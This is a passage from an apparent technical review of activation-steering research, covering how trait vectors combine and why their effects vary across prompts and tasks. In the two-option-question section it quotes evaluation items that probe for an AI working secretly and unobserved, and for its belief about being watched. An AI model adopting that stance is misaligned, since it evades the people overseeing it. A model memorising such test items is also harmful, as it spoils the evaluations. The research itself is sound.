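The effects of the inventive and nervous vectors add almost perfectly, even though inventiveness seems to suppress nervousness when the vectors are averaged. At a coefficient of 2, the inventive vector alone gives an inventive score of 96.1, and the nervous vector alone gives a nervous score of 96.8. Averaging the vectors at that strength is the same as adding each at a coefficient of 1. Feng and colleagues measured this mixture and found an inventive score of 87.9 and a nervous score of 44.8, which are losses of 8 and 52 points. By Subbiah and colleagues'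 measure, the average loss is 30 points, almost the same as the tuned mean's loss in the same Qwen model.

The loss from averaging two vectors has three parts. In the notation used earlier, with all scores measured on the first vector's trait:

E(a) − E(a/2, b/2) = [E(a) − E(a/2)] + [E(0) − E(b/2)] − I

The first bracket is the loss from dilution. The second is how much the other vector alone would lower the trait, and I is the interaction term at the halved strengths. For nervousness in the example above, dilution accounts for 51.2 of the 52.0 points, the inventive vector's side effect for 0.2, and interference for 0.6.

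Subbiah and colleagues report only the left-hand side of this equation, so we can't tell from their losses how much interference there was. Their finding that one trait tends to dominate the other, especially under the unit-norm method, does point to dilution. That method gives each vector in a pair a push about as long as the average trait vector, roughly a coefficient of 1, whereas they considered coefficients up to 5.5 when tuning. A trait that responds well to a small push, as inventiveness does, would stay strong at that level, while a trait that needs a large push would nearly disappear.

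The different-layers method keeps each vector at its tuned coefficient, so dilution can't explain its losses. But the researchers had tuned each vector for the highest trait score that kept the text coherent, so many vectors were probably already close to the strongest push possible without making the text incoherent, and adding a second one would exceed that limit. If the two pushes are equally long and at right angles, their sum is 41% longer than either.

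The resulting text had coherence scores of 40.5 and 47.7, so the traits may have weakened because the model was no longer writing properly. The trait scores would still fail to add, but this would have little to do with the particular traits. A simple control would replace the second trait vector with a random vector of the same length. If the first trait weakened just as much, the cause would be the size of the change to the model's activations. Subbiah and colleagues don't report such a control.

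### What orthogonalizing changes

These results don't clearly show that orthogonalizing the vectors matters, though it should have helped if overlap between them were the main problem. Orthogonalizing lost 3.2 points less than the different-layers method in Llama and 1.9 points more in Qwen, but each loss has a standard error of 2.4 to 2.9 points.

Some algebra shows why orthogonalizing might achieve so little. Take two vectors v₁ and v₂ of equal length, with cosine similarity c and the same coefficient. Removing the second vector's overlap with the first leaves v₂ − cv₁, so the sum becomes

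v₁ + (v₂ − cv₁) = (1 − c)v₁ + v₂

Orthogonalizing the second vector against the first before adding them is equivalent to changing the first vector's coefficient. If the vectors have equal lengths and coefficients and their cosine similarity is 0.3, that coefficient falls by 30%. If the cosine similarity is negative, the coefficient rises. With unequal lengths or coefficients, the equivalence still holds, but the size of the change differs. At a single layer, orthogonalizing therefore can't produce any mixture that couldn't also be reached by choosing different coefficients.

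Ogasawara, Oozeer and Abdullah (2026) report a better result in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They too found that simply combining the vectors makes traits interfere, but orthogonalizing the vectors let a model show one behaviour without bringing on the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict Subbiah and colleagues. If a warmth vector also makes a model sycophantic, removing its overlap with the sycophancy vector could stop that side effect. It would not guarantee that two traits stay at full strength when a developer wants both.

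Ogasawara and colleagues also found the range of strengths over which each vector works best, and they developed a method that sets the activations to a chosen trait level instead of pushing them by a fixed amount. Their success may therefore depend on controlling the strength as well as on removing the overlap.

Removing the overlap between vectors can also remove much of their effect. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tested this with several families of vectors that change how a model describes itself. Vectors based on Big Five profiles kept an average of 76% of their effect when the researchers removed one other family's directions at a time, but only 33% when they removed the other families' directions together. The study concerns self-reports, and removing whole families of directions is more drastic than orthogonalizing two vectors.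 Still, the result suggests that the loss could grow quickly as developers add more traits.

One likely source of overlap is a component shared by all trait vectors. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, found signs of one in model merging, a related method that changes a model's weights instead of its activations. They trained ten copies of a model, one to be high and one to be low in each Big Five trait, and subtracted the original weights from each copy to get ten vectors. Cosine similarities between the vectors were above 0.3. Subtracting either the "high" or the "low" vector from the original model lowered its score on all five traits. If the vectors encoded only the traits, subtracting a "low" vector should have raised the score. Sun and colleagues attribute the overlap to conversational habits shared by all the training dialogues.

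When vectors share a component, it makes up more of their sum as the number of vectors grows. Suppose that five vectors of equal length each consist of the same common part plus a distinctive part at right angles to the common part and to the other distinctive parts, and that each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3. The common part makes up 30% of each vector's squared length but 68% of the squared length of their sum. Averaging the five would keep the common part at full strength and reduce each distinctive part to a fifth. A developer who combined many activation vectors with this structure would mostly be adding what they share, such as a chattier register, and the individual traits would fade.

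### 171 pairs of traits

Zeng and colleagues tested every pair of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest in their study. They compared each trait's score in the mixture with its maximum score under single steering, and sorted the pairs into three groups:

- Constructive: both traits score at least 50, and neither has fallen by more than 20 points.
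- Dominant: one trait scores at least 50, and the other has fallen by more than 20 points.
- Destructive: both traits have fallen by more than 20 points.

They counted 64 constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive pairs. As the criteria stand, some pairs could belong to two groups and others to none. If one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 80 to 20, the pair is both dominant and destructive. Feng and colleagues' mixture of inventive and nervous, one of the clearest cases of additive effects in this literature, would fit none of the groups. Neither score falls by even one point, but the nervous score of 44.8 is below 50, so the pair would fail the test for a constructive pair.

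The results look worse after separating the pairs by type. Three of the 19 traits were natural, meaning the model already showed them strongly without steering, and the other 16 were steerable.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
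| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

Only 35 of the 120 pairs of steerable traits, or 29%, were constructive, and the average trait in these pairs scored about 36.

Zeng and colleagues found no destructive pair that included a natural trait, and conclude that natural traits act as anchors, but such pairs are a weak test of whether effects add. The model shows a natural trait without steering, so the trait can score well in a mixture even if its vector does nothing. When both traits are natural, there is almost no effect to combine. When one is natural and the other steerable, the experiment mainly shows whether steering toward the steerable trait removes a default behaviour, and whether the natural trait's vector weakens the steerable trait. The 120 pairs of steerable traits are therefore the relevant ones.

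The averages also give reason to doubt the labels. Both traits in a constructive pair must score at least 50, so their combined score must be at least 100. Given the averages that Zeng and colleagues report for each outcome and type of pair, the 26 constructive pairs with one natural trait had an average combined score of at most 107. The natural traits in those pairs would then have averaged at most 57, although natural traits averaged about 86 when paired with each other. The dominant pairs with one natural trait would have had a higher average combined score, at least 133. The researchers may have counted some pairs as constructive even though one trait scored below 50. If so, the share of usable mixtures is lower than the labels imply.

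### What the pairwise study leaves open

These results are hard to generalise because Zeng and colleagues tested the pairs only with both vectors at a coefficient of 2.5, the strongest setting for each vector. The vectors in the destructive pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24. If the two vectors are equally long, the push along each one's direction is as large as that of a single vector at a coefficient of 3.1, which is higher than any used in the single-trait experiments. Pairs that are destructive at this strength might combine well at a coefficient of 1, where Feng and colleagues found additive effects. Zeng and colleagues also report no coherence scores for the mixtures.

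Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their vectors with random ones. This omission matters at least as much for pairs of traits as for single traits. Anger might weaken when combined with sarcasm because the two traits interfere, or because adding any other vector of that size would disrupt the text.

The size of the push can't fully explain the destructive pairs, since 35 pairs of steerable traits were constructive at the same coefficients. However, the vectors differ in length, so the same coefficient can produce pushes of different sizes. Anger, impoliteness and sarcasm appear in many of the destructive pairs, as one would expect if a few vectors were long or disruptive enough to damage almost any mixture. If the problem were interference between particular traits, a vector would more likely combine well with some steerable traits and badly with others. Zeng and colleagues'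 full table of pairs could help distinguish these possibilities.

The meaning of the traits may also explain some of the failures. Zeng and colleagues deliberately chose traits so that some pairs, such as somber and humorous, would be likely to clash. A somber vector presumably makes text less funny on its own, so such a pair could fail the test even if the effects added exactly. A pair could also pass the test when the effects don't add. Suppose a text starts with a warmth score of 40, a warmth vector alone raises it to 80, and an agreeableness vector alone raises it to 60. If the mixture also scores 80, warmth has lost nothing and the pair may count as constructive, but exact addition would give 100, so the interaction term is −20.

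Zeng and colleagues could calculate the interaction terms without much more steering. They already have texts steered by each vector alone, but they would need to score those texts on the other 18 traits as well, for example by having a judge rate the somber vector's texts for humour. Together with scores for the unsteered texts, these scores would supply the missing values of E(b) and E(0) for every pair, as long as the layer and coefficient matched.

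Overlap between the vectors predicts the outcome only weakly. The average cosine similarity was 0.24 in destructive pairs, 0.13 in constructive ones and −0.02 in dominant ones. Destructive pairs, the worst outcome, had the highest average, as Kang and colleagues' conjecture about orthogonality would suggest. But dominant pairs averaged closer to zero than constructive ones, and one of the two traits still weakened badly. An average near zero can also result from strong positive and negative similarities that cancel out. Zeng and colleagues themselves conclude that cosine similarity is useful but insufficient.

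### Working back from a joint vector

The usual experiment adds two single-trait vectors and tests whether the sum produces both traits. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead make one vector directly for both traits, then test whether it is a combination of the two single-trait vectors. They call this backtracking.

The researchers took their traits from Carl Jung's theory of personality, which distinguishes thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. The theory has little support in modern psychology, and they use its eight categories only as labels for tendencies they can measure. They had a large Llama model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Jay Gatsby and Aladdin. The models under study then filled in a questionnaire as each character, which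 gave the character eight scores.

To make a single vector, they took the ten characters with the highest scores for one tendency and the ten with the lowest, had the model answer five open questions as each of them, and computed the difference in means. For a joint vector they did the same but ranked the characters by the sum of two scores. They then looked for the weights that bring a combination of the single vectors as close as possible to the joint vector:

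u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The residual r is the part of the joint vector that no combination of the two single vectors can reproduce. The joint vector has length 1, so the residual's length would be 0 for a perfect match and is close to 1 for a random vector. Zai and colleagues tested twelve joint targets in each of three models.

| Average length of the residual | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
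|---|---|---|---|
| The two matching single vectors | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Two unrelated single vectors | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

By Pythagoras's theorem, a residual of 0.38 means that only about 14% of the joint vector's squared length lies outside the plane of the two single vectors. The joint vector is about 22 degrees from that plane. Even unrelated vectors account for about 41% of the squared length in Llama and Qwen, which again suggests that trait vectors have much in common. Introverted sensing with extraverted intuition was the worst match in every model, with residuals of 0.60 to 0.68.

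Zai and colleagues conclude that single vectors capture part of the structure of a joint target but not all of it. This is reasonable, though their method could make the residual too small or too large. A character with a very high combined score may also be among the top ten for one of the two tendencies. The joint and single vectors would then share some activations, which would make them similar however the model combines traits. But ten characters is a small group, and random differences between groups would add to the residual. The researchers could estimate that error by making each joint vector twice, from separate sets of characters.

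The best combination often weights the two vectors very unequally. For introverted thinking and extraverted intuition in Llama, the weights were 0.93 and 0.25. In half of Gemma's twelve cases, one weight was 0.15 or less, so the joint vector was nearly the same as one of the single vectors. Zai and colleagues therefore warn against reading Gemma's small residuals as evidence of better composition. A developer who gave both vectors equal coefficients would often miss the joint direction even when a good combination exists.

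The test also covers only the vectors, not their effects. Zai and colleagues steered Llama with one joint vector, for thinking and intuition, and it moved both questionnaire scores. They did not check whether the fitted combination would have the same effect. The residual might do nothing, like a component in the null space, or it might be what allows the two tendencies to appear together. Steering separately with the joint vector, the fitted combination and the residual would help to decide between these possibilities.

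Task vectors may be easier to split into parts than vectors for personality traits. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text, adding the vectors for the parts of a visual reasoning task approximates the vector for the whole task. However, the researchers designed those tasks to have clearly separate parts, and personality traits are not designed that way.

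### Why the studies disagree

Kang and colleagues note that earlier studies of added vectors reached conflicting results and that none isolated the cause. The results conflict partly because the studies used different strengths and compared their mixtures with different things.

| Study | Strength of each vector | What the mixture had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, inventive and nervous | Coefficient of 1 | The sum of the separate effects |
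| Zeng and colleagues | Coefficient of 2.5 | Each trait's maximum score under single steering |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Tuned for one vector at a time, then reduced in some methods | Each trait's single-vector score |
| Kang and colleagues | Tuned separately for each attribute | A prompt that asks for the same attributes |

Only Feng and colleagues' comparison measures additivity. The others measure whether a mixture is good enough for some purpose, which may matter more to a developer. A pair of vectors can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues could both be right if two traits add predictably at moderate strength but most pairs of steerable traits fail at maximum strength.

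Steering strength is the most promising explanation for the remaining disagreement, but the evidence for it is indirect. Subbiah and colleagues found a trade-off between trait scores and coherence, but their results don't include matched single-vector scores at each strength. Feng and colleagues varied only one coefficient in one pair. None of these studies measured the interaction term for many pairs while raising both coefficients step by step. If excessive strength is the cause, the term should be near zero at low coefficients and grow more negative as the text begins to break down, whereas if the traits themselves interfere, some pairs should show a clear interaction while the text is still coherent.

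A fixed strength may also be wrong at some points in a text. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) describes jointly trained gates that adjust each vector's strength to the context. With these gates, ordinary difference-in-means vectors combined well, and the models kept more general knowledge than with constant strengths. This suggests that the vectors were adequate and that the constant strength was part of the problem. The result doesn't show that the vectors' effects add, because the gates can learn to compensate for interference.

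In more direct tests of the choice of layer, adding vectors at separate layers helped in van der Weij and colleagues' experiments but made little difference in Subbiah and colleagues'. The second comparison was narrow, since each vector's best layer was either 16 or 20, and vectors that shared a best layer were placed only one layer apart. In Qwen, the unit-norm method lost half as many points at layer 20 as at layer 16, although the push was about the same size relative to the average vector at each layer. But coherence also fell by 21 points, so steering at the later layer may simply have had a stronger effect.

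Several groups have also tried to remove or avoid overlap. Ghasemi and colleagues used rotation, and Hoppe and colleagues used sequential training. Because performance dropped without sequential training, Hoppe and colleagues conclude that interference is the main obstacle to steering several traits. Their experiment shows that the training helps, but the training also changes the vectors, so the improvement could come from better single vectors as well as from less interference. Ghasemi and colleagues also point out that a long vector can dominate a sum even when it is orthogonal to the others.

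How well two vectors combine may also depend on the kind of attribute each one controls, but these studies test this explanation least. Kang and colleagues' best combinations involve the language of a reply, which leaves nearly every other quality of the text free to vary. A German text, for example, can be brief, angry or funny. Two moods have to be expressed in the same words, and some pairs hardly fit in one text. This could explain why language and refusal combine better than somber and humorous, even if the model represents both pairs in the same way.

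Testing that explanation would require steering for both kinds of attribute in one model, with equally strong single effects and the same measure of success. It would also require knowing how compatible the attributes are in ordinary writing. One way to estimate this is to give the same model a well-written prompt for each of Zeng and colleagues' 120 pairs of steerable traits and have the same judge score the results. If a model can't write a text that is both somber and humorous even when prompted to, the two vectors' failure to produce one is little evidence of a problem with steering.

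## How one vector's effect varies across prompts and tasks

Steering with a single vector avoids interference between traits, but the vector still has to work on prompts that weren't used to make it. If its effect varies, the vector may be noisy because researchers estimated it from too few examples, or the variation may be an artefact of the test, caused for example by how the answers are worded. Either explanation would fit the method view. Alternatively, the model may respond to the same direction differently in different contexts. That would fit the style view, and it would be a problem for the building-block view unless the effect depended on context in a simple, regular way.

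### Two-option questions

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse this variation input by input. They used 40 datasets, almost all from a collection of questions that a language model wrote to probe other models' personalities and opinions. One question gives the statement "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", asks whether the model would say it, and offers the options "(A) No" and "(B) Yes". The researchers calculated each input's steerability in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

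In every dataset, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some. Inputs usually formed one broad cluster in datasets with high median steerability, but often formed two in datasets with a low median, sometimes with one below zero. In many of these datasets, nearly half of the inputs had negative steerability. A badly chosen layer probably isn't the reason, because when Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used.

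Even a vector that has nothing to do with the trait would be expected to make about half of the inputs anti-steerable, meaning that steering shifts the model away from the trait. Tan and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so A expresses the trait on about half of the inputs and B on the rest. If steering raises the logit of A relative to B by the same amount every time, it favours the trait on half of the inputs and works against it on the other half, so the average effect is zero. A dataset with 50% anti-steerable inputs is therefore one where the vector is useless, not one where it reliably backfires.

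A vector can therefore pass this test only if its effect on the letters changes with the input. The model has to link the trait to the right letter in each question, so that a shift toward the trait makes that letter more likely. Free text doesn't require this step, so a vector that fails on two-option questions might still make a paragraph warmer.

### Answer position and the word "Yes"

Tan and colleagues found that some of the variation in steering's effect came from how the question was laid out. In a dataset about accepting a harmless change of goals, steering worked better when option B expressed the trait. In a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model, steering worked better when option A expressed the trait. Steering also tended to work better when "Yes" expressed the trait than when "No" did, although this too differed between datasets.

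A bias of this kind can produce the two clusters. As a made-up example, suppose the trait contributes 1 to every input's steerability, and the layout adds 1.5 when the trait's option is B and subtracts 1.5 when it is A. Steerability is then 2.5 for inputs where the trait's option is B and −0.5 for inputs where it is A.

The usual remedies don't remove this bias. It remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the examples they used to make the vectors. Correcting a model's general tendency to choose one letter changes its starting point but not the slope. The bias between "Yes" and "No" may come from the task itself. A sociable model answers "Yes" to "I love parties" and "No" to "I avoid parties", and the second answer requires it to reject the opposite of the trait. A sociability vector may have less influence on that extra step.

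For some datasets, letter and word together explained much of the variation in steerability. These failures are artefacts, which supports the method view. For other datasets, most of the variation was unexplained, and Tan and colleagues suspect further biases of the same kind.

### Seven ways to make the vector

If the vectors were noisy estimates, better training data should make them more reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, provides the fullest test of this. It extends the experiments in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Both use Llama-2-7b-Chat and the same 36 datasets, nearly all of which Tan and colleagues had also used, so they don't provide independent confirmation on other models.

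Braun made each vector from prompts that included one or more of three things: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. This gives seven types of prompt, since the positive and negative prompts would be identical without any of the three. For each dataset and type of prompt, Braun made a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 other questions, always in the same plain format.

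No type of prompt was clearly best. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way was between 29% and 43% for every type, and ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. These shares aren't quite comparable to Tan and colleagues' figures, because Braun counts an input as anti-steerable if a coefficient of 1 lowers the logit difference at all, whereas Tan and colleagues fit a line through seven coefficients.

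Noise in the vectors is unlikely to explain these shares. Braun repeatedly drew small samples of examples and compared the resulting vectors with one made from 500. With 150 examples, the cosine similarity was already above 0.95 for most datasets. The measurement adds no randomness either, because the logits come from a single pass through the model, which gives the same result each time. The errors therefore occur even when the vector is well estimated, and collecting more examples of the same kind wouldn't remove them.

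The seven vectors for one behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between types of prompt. Yet they succeeded and failed on much the same datasets, with correlations across datasets above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Tan and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.77 between steerability in Llama and in Qwen, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Whether a behaviour is easy to steer seems to depend mostly on the dataset.

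Across individual questions, Braun found that the vectors' effects were much more weakly correlated. The effects of the vector made from five worked examples were even negatively correlated with those of many others. If steering failed on a question because of how the model represents the trait there, it should fail with every reasonable vector. The differences between vectors therefore suggest that many single failures come from the particular vector, as the method view predicts.

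### Agreement between examples

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that would predict which datasets are steerable. The first is how closely the activation differences from the training examples agree in direction. Each difference is the activation with the trait's answer minus the activation with the other answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If they all point roughly the same way, the average represents them well.

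Two small datasets with two examples each, in two dimensions, illustrate this:

| | Dataset with high agreement | Dataset with low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (1, 3) and (1, −3) |
| Length of each difference | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Steering vector | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine of each difference with the vector | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| How far the vector carries an input along its own difference | 90% | 10% |

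The individual differences are equally long in both datasets, but in the second they mostly cancel, leaving a short vector that matches none of their directions. If a new input's difference were (−1, 3), its cosine with that vector would be −0.32, so the vector would push the input slightly the wrong way.

In Braun's data, activation differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, this ratio is the inverse of their average cosine with the vector. The typical cosine would then be about 0.5 (an angle of about 60 degrees) in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) in the least steerable. Even a vector that steers well therefore only roughly matches the individual differences, which point in quite different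 directions.

Higher agreement among activation differences correlated with a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs, but it may not make vectors reliable. Prompts with instructions gave much higher agreement. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten examples were enough for a nearly stable vector in most datasets, but those vectors steered no better than the rest. A likely reason is that the same instruction precedes every positive example, so each difference includes the instruction's effect, and the differences resemble one another whether or not they capture the behaviour. A developer could use agreement to compare behaviours, but it would be a poor guide to choosing between prompts.

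### Separation along the vector

The second predictor is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the vector. Braun projected every training activation onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

where the typical spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. Put the averages at −1 and 1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and for bell-shaped groups only about 2% of the activations are on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% are on the wrong side. In the second case the model's own activations for trait-showing answers often look like activations for the other answer, at least along this line.

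Datasets with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. However, neither spread nor overlap can by itself reverse the effect of steering, because adding the vector moves every activation, including those of anti-steerable inputs, the same distance in the same direction along the line. The reversal must happen in the later layers, where the model turns the new activation into a preference between A and B. The two predictors describe the activations before those layers, so they can indicate which datasets will steer unreliably but don't explain why steering fails on a given question.

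### Is a fixed push too simple?

Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour is too complex for a single direction. Ordinary steering pushes every input in the same direction by the same amount, so no single vector will suit inputs that need different pushes. This would explain why richer training prompts didn't help.

Adding the same vector at the same strength to every input could fail because the inputs need different strengths or because they need different directions. Braun's results suggest that the inputs need different directions. The lengths of the activation differences varied by about the same proportion in steerable and unsteerable datasets, and they clustered around one typical value in each. Changing the coefficient from input to input would therefore probably not be enough.

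But activation differences may also disagree in direction because, as Tan and colleagues mention, a dataset mixes several behaviours that the model represents separately, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the model represents a behaviour nonlinearly. Questions about ambition, for example, could include some about money and others about influence, each with a clear direction of its own. A single averaged vector would work poorly for both, but a supporter of the building-block view could respond by splitting the dataset and making two vectors. One could test this by grouping the activation differences by direction and steering each group with its own average. If the separate vectors worked reliably, the problem would be the mix of behaviours in the dataset.

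Braun also projected the activations onto directions chosen to separate the two kinds of answer, including the weights of a linear classifier. Along these directions, even the least steerable datasets showed little or no overlap. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly and that the difference in means has missed it, because Braun used the same activations to find the directions and to draw the plot. Each dataset had only 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate them perfectly, however they are labelled. Activations that the classifier had not seen would be a fairer test.

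### Different instructions around the same question

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors keep working when the prompt changes. For a dataset about whether a model thinks humans are watching it, they added "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite, either as the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. They made vectors with the ordinary prompt and tested them on questions with an encouraging or discouraging user message. In a harder version, they made the vector from questions with an encouraging system prompt and tested it on questions with a discouraging user message, or the reverse.

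Steering usually still worked after these prompt changes. The rank correlation between a dataset's steerability under the original prompt and under a changed one was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But average steerability fell, especially in Qwen. The rank correlations don't reflect this drop, since they would be perfect even if every vector lost half its strength.

To separate the vector's contribution from that of the new prompt, Tan and colleagues divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector made under the new prompt:

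relative steerability = (slope with the transferred vector) / (slope with a vector made for this prompt)

A relative steerability of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as one made for the new prompt. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation between relative steerability and the difference in unsteered behaviour was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, but it matters in practice because developers usually steer to get behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

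The vectors' directions followed a clearer pattern. When a model's unsteered behaviour differed more between two prompts, the vectors made under those prompts had lower cosine similarity (correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen). This is good evidence that the directions depend systematically on context, since noise would not follow the model's behaviour so closely.

Vectors made under encouraging and discouraging prompts could differ even if the direction for the trait itself stays the same. Choosing the answer that shows the trait means obeying a prompt that encourages it and disobeying one that discourages it. If t is the trait's direction and o is the direction for obedience, the vector made under encouragement is t + o and the one made under discouragement is t − o. If o is at right angles to t and half as long, these two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, although t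 is identical in both. A supporter of the building-block view could hope to remove o by averaging them.

(One of the 40 datasets may add a little confusion here. It concerns the belief that AI is no existential threat to humanity, but the prompt that should encourage this belief, as the appendix prints it, tells the model that AI systems very likely do pose such a threat.)

Tan and colleagues connect these tests to the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a vector's success on prompts like those it came from is evidence only that the model is locally linear. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that the same direction works across the whole space. The transfer results are therefore moderately encouraging for the building-block view, and more encouraging than the variation within a single dataset.

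### From letters to prose

These results come from two-option questions and may only partly apply to a trait vector in a conversation. Tan and colleagues justify using such questions with earlier work by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, who found that a model's choices on them generally agree with what it writes in open-ended answers. They also found that when a reply begins with A or B, the rest of it usually fits that option. This supports using the questions to compare behaviours on average. It doesn't establish that the inputs on which steering fails when the model answers with a letter would also fail in prose, and the biases toward a letter or toward "Yes" can't arise in the same form when the model writes an email.

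Free text is a noisier measure than logits. A model that samples its words can write a warmer or colder reply to the same prompt by chance, and the judge's rating adds further variation. Researchers would need several replies to a prompt, both with and without steering, to call it anti-steerable in free text.

Subbiah and colleagues offer some evidence from free text, but it covers whole traits rather than single prompts. Of their 36 writing styles, six ranked in the top ten for both Llama and Qwen: bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capital letters for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. Six ranked in the bottom ten for both: tweets, screenplays, rhyme, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and the third person. When steering failed, Llama more often produced text without the style, while Qwen more often produced incoherent text. Some styles worked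 very well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models often use anyway and that affect a whole text. It works less well for unusual devices that belong only in certain places, such as rhymes at the ends of lines. This makes sense because the vector pushes every token equally. But steering also works well for rhetorical questions and capital letters, which appear only in some places, and badly for the third person, which affects a whole text. How often models already use a style may therefore matter more than how much of the text it affects.

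### From short questions to emails and summaries

Subbiah and colleagues then tested whether vectors tuned on short questions, such as how to make good coffee, would work in longer writing tasks. The models wrote 100 emails and 125 summaries based on source documents, with 25 documents from each of nine sources. The researchers paired each source with its own styles, such as similes and the manner of a children's book for news articles, or headers and tweets for one set of forum posts.

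Many styles scored quite differently on the new tasks, and more of them weakened in summaries than in emails. In both models, headers and second-person narration transferred poorly, while tweet style came out much more strongly than on the short questions. Subbiah and colleagues think that vectors may capture aspects of a style that are specific to one task, and that summaries leave less room for style because they are impersonal.

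The scores don't separate the vector's effect from what the model would have written anyway. Let E_q stand for the trait score on short questions and E_w for the score on writing tasks, with a for the vector and 0 for no vector. The loss in transfer is

E_q(a) − E_w(a) = [E_q(0) − E_w(0)] + [effect on questions − effect on writing tasks]

where each effect is the steered score minus the unsteered one. Suppose that an unsteered model scores 50 for headers when it gives advice and 5 when it summarises a forum post, and that the vector adds 30 points in both cases (invented numbers). The score drops from 80 to 35, although the vector works equally well on both tasks. The gain for tweets could have the same explanation in reverse, because a summary of a forum post is already short and a good deal closer to a tweet than an explanation of the benefits of exercise. Subbiah and colleagues compare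 only the steered scores, so the size of each part is unknown.

The judge apparently changed from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4o along with the task, and the two models may have different thresholds for how many headers make a text "header-structured". Subbiah and colleagues say that performance depends on both the task and the judge.

The tuning method probably exaggerates the losses too, because each style's setting was chosen for scoring best on just five questions. Some of those top scores will have been lucky, and lucky scores tend to fall on any new test, even one with the same kind of question. Unusually low scores also tend to rise, and tweet style had been among the ten worst. Scoring the chosen settings on fresh short questions, with and without steering, would show how much of the change is due to the new task.

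These results fit the style view, since the context clearly affects how much of a style appears in the text. But they fit about as well with a cautious building-block view, in which each vector adds its usual amount to a starting point that varies by task. The difference hardly matters to a developer who wants a summary with headers, because the coefficient that worked for advice is wrong for summaries under either view.

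### How context moves a concept

Dependence on context could also arise deeper in the model. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how a word's activations change with the sentence around it. They used 23 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

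For about 1,000 words, they recorded the activation at the word in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word. They then did the same with five other sentences, which directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The shift of a word w in context c is

shift(w, c) = (activation of w in context c) − (activation of w in the neutral sentence)

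Context shifted each word differently, rather than adding the same vector to every word. The direction in which the shifts varied most accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variation.

The shifts still had a good deal in common. Hu and colleagues measured the angle between each shift and the average shift, and their figures correspond to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. The average direction therefore accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of a shift's squared length, which fits their description of single-vector steering as a useful approximation that leaves out meaningful structure.

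Some of the variation between words follows a pattern. Concrete words shifted in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning shifted less. These correlations were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4 in size. The pattern also carried over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how 20% of the words would shift in one model by taking weighted averages of that model's shifts for the other 80%. The weights came from a different model and reflected how similarly the words shifted there. These predictions were consistently better than those from shuffled weights, which would not happen if the variation were just random noise in each model.

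These findings suggest how a fixed trait vector could fail even though the model represents the trait in an orderly way. Treat warmth and coldness as two concepts, and let v₀ be the difference between their activations in a neutral context. In context c, the difference becomes

v_c = v₀ + shift(warmth, c) − shift(coldness, c)

If the context shifts both concepts equally, the shifts cancel and the old vector is still correct; otherwise, the old vector is off by the difference between the shifts. For example, if the old vector v₀ is (2, 0) and the shifts differ by (−1, 2), then the new vector v_c is (1, 2), which is 63 degrees away from v₀. The vector from the first context might therefore work poorly in the second, even if the model distinguishes warmth from coldness well in both.

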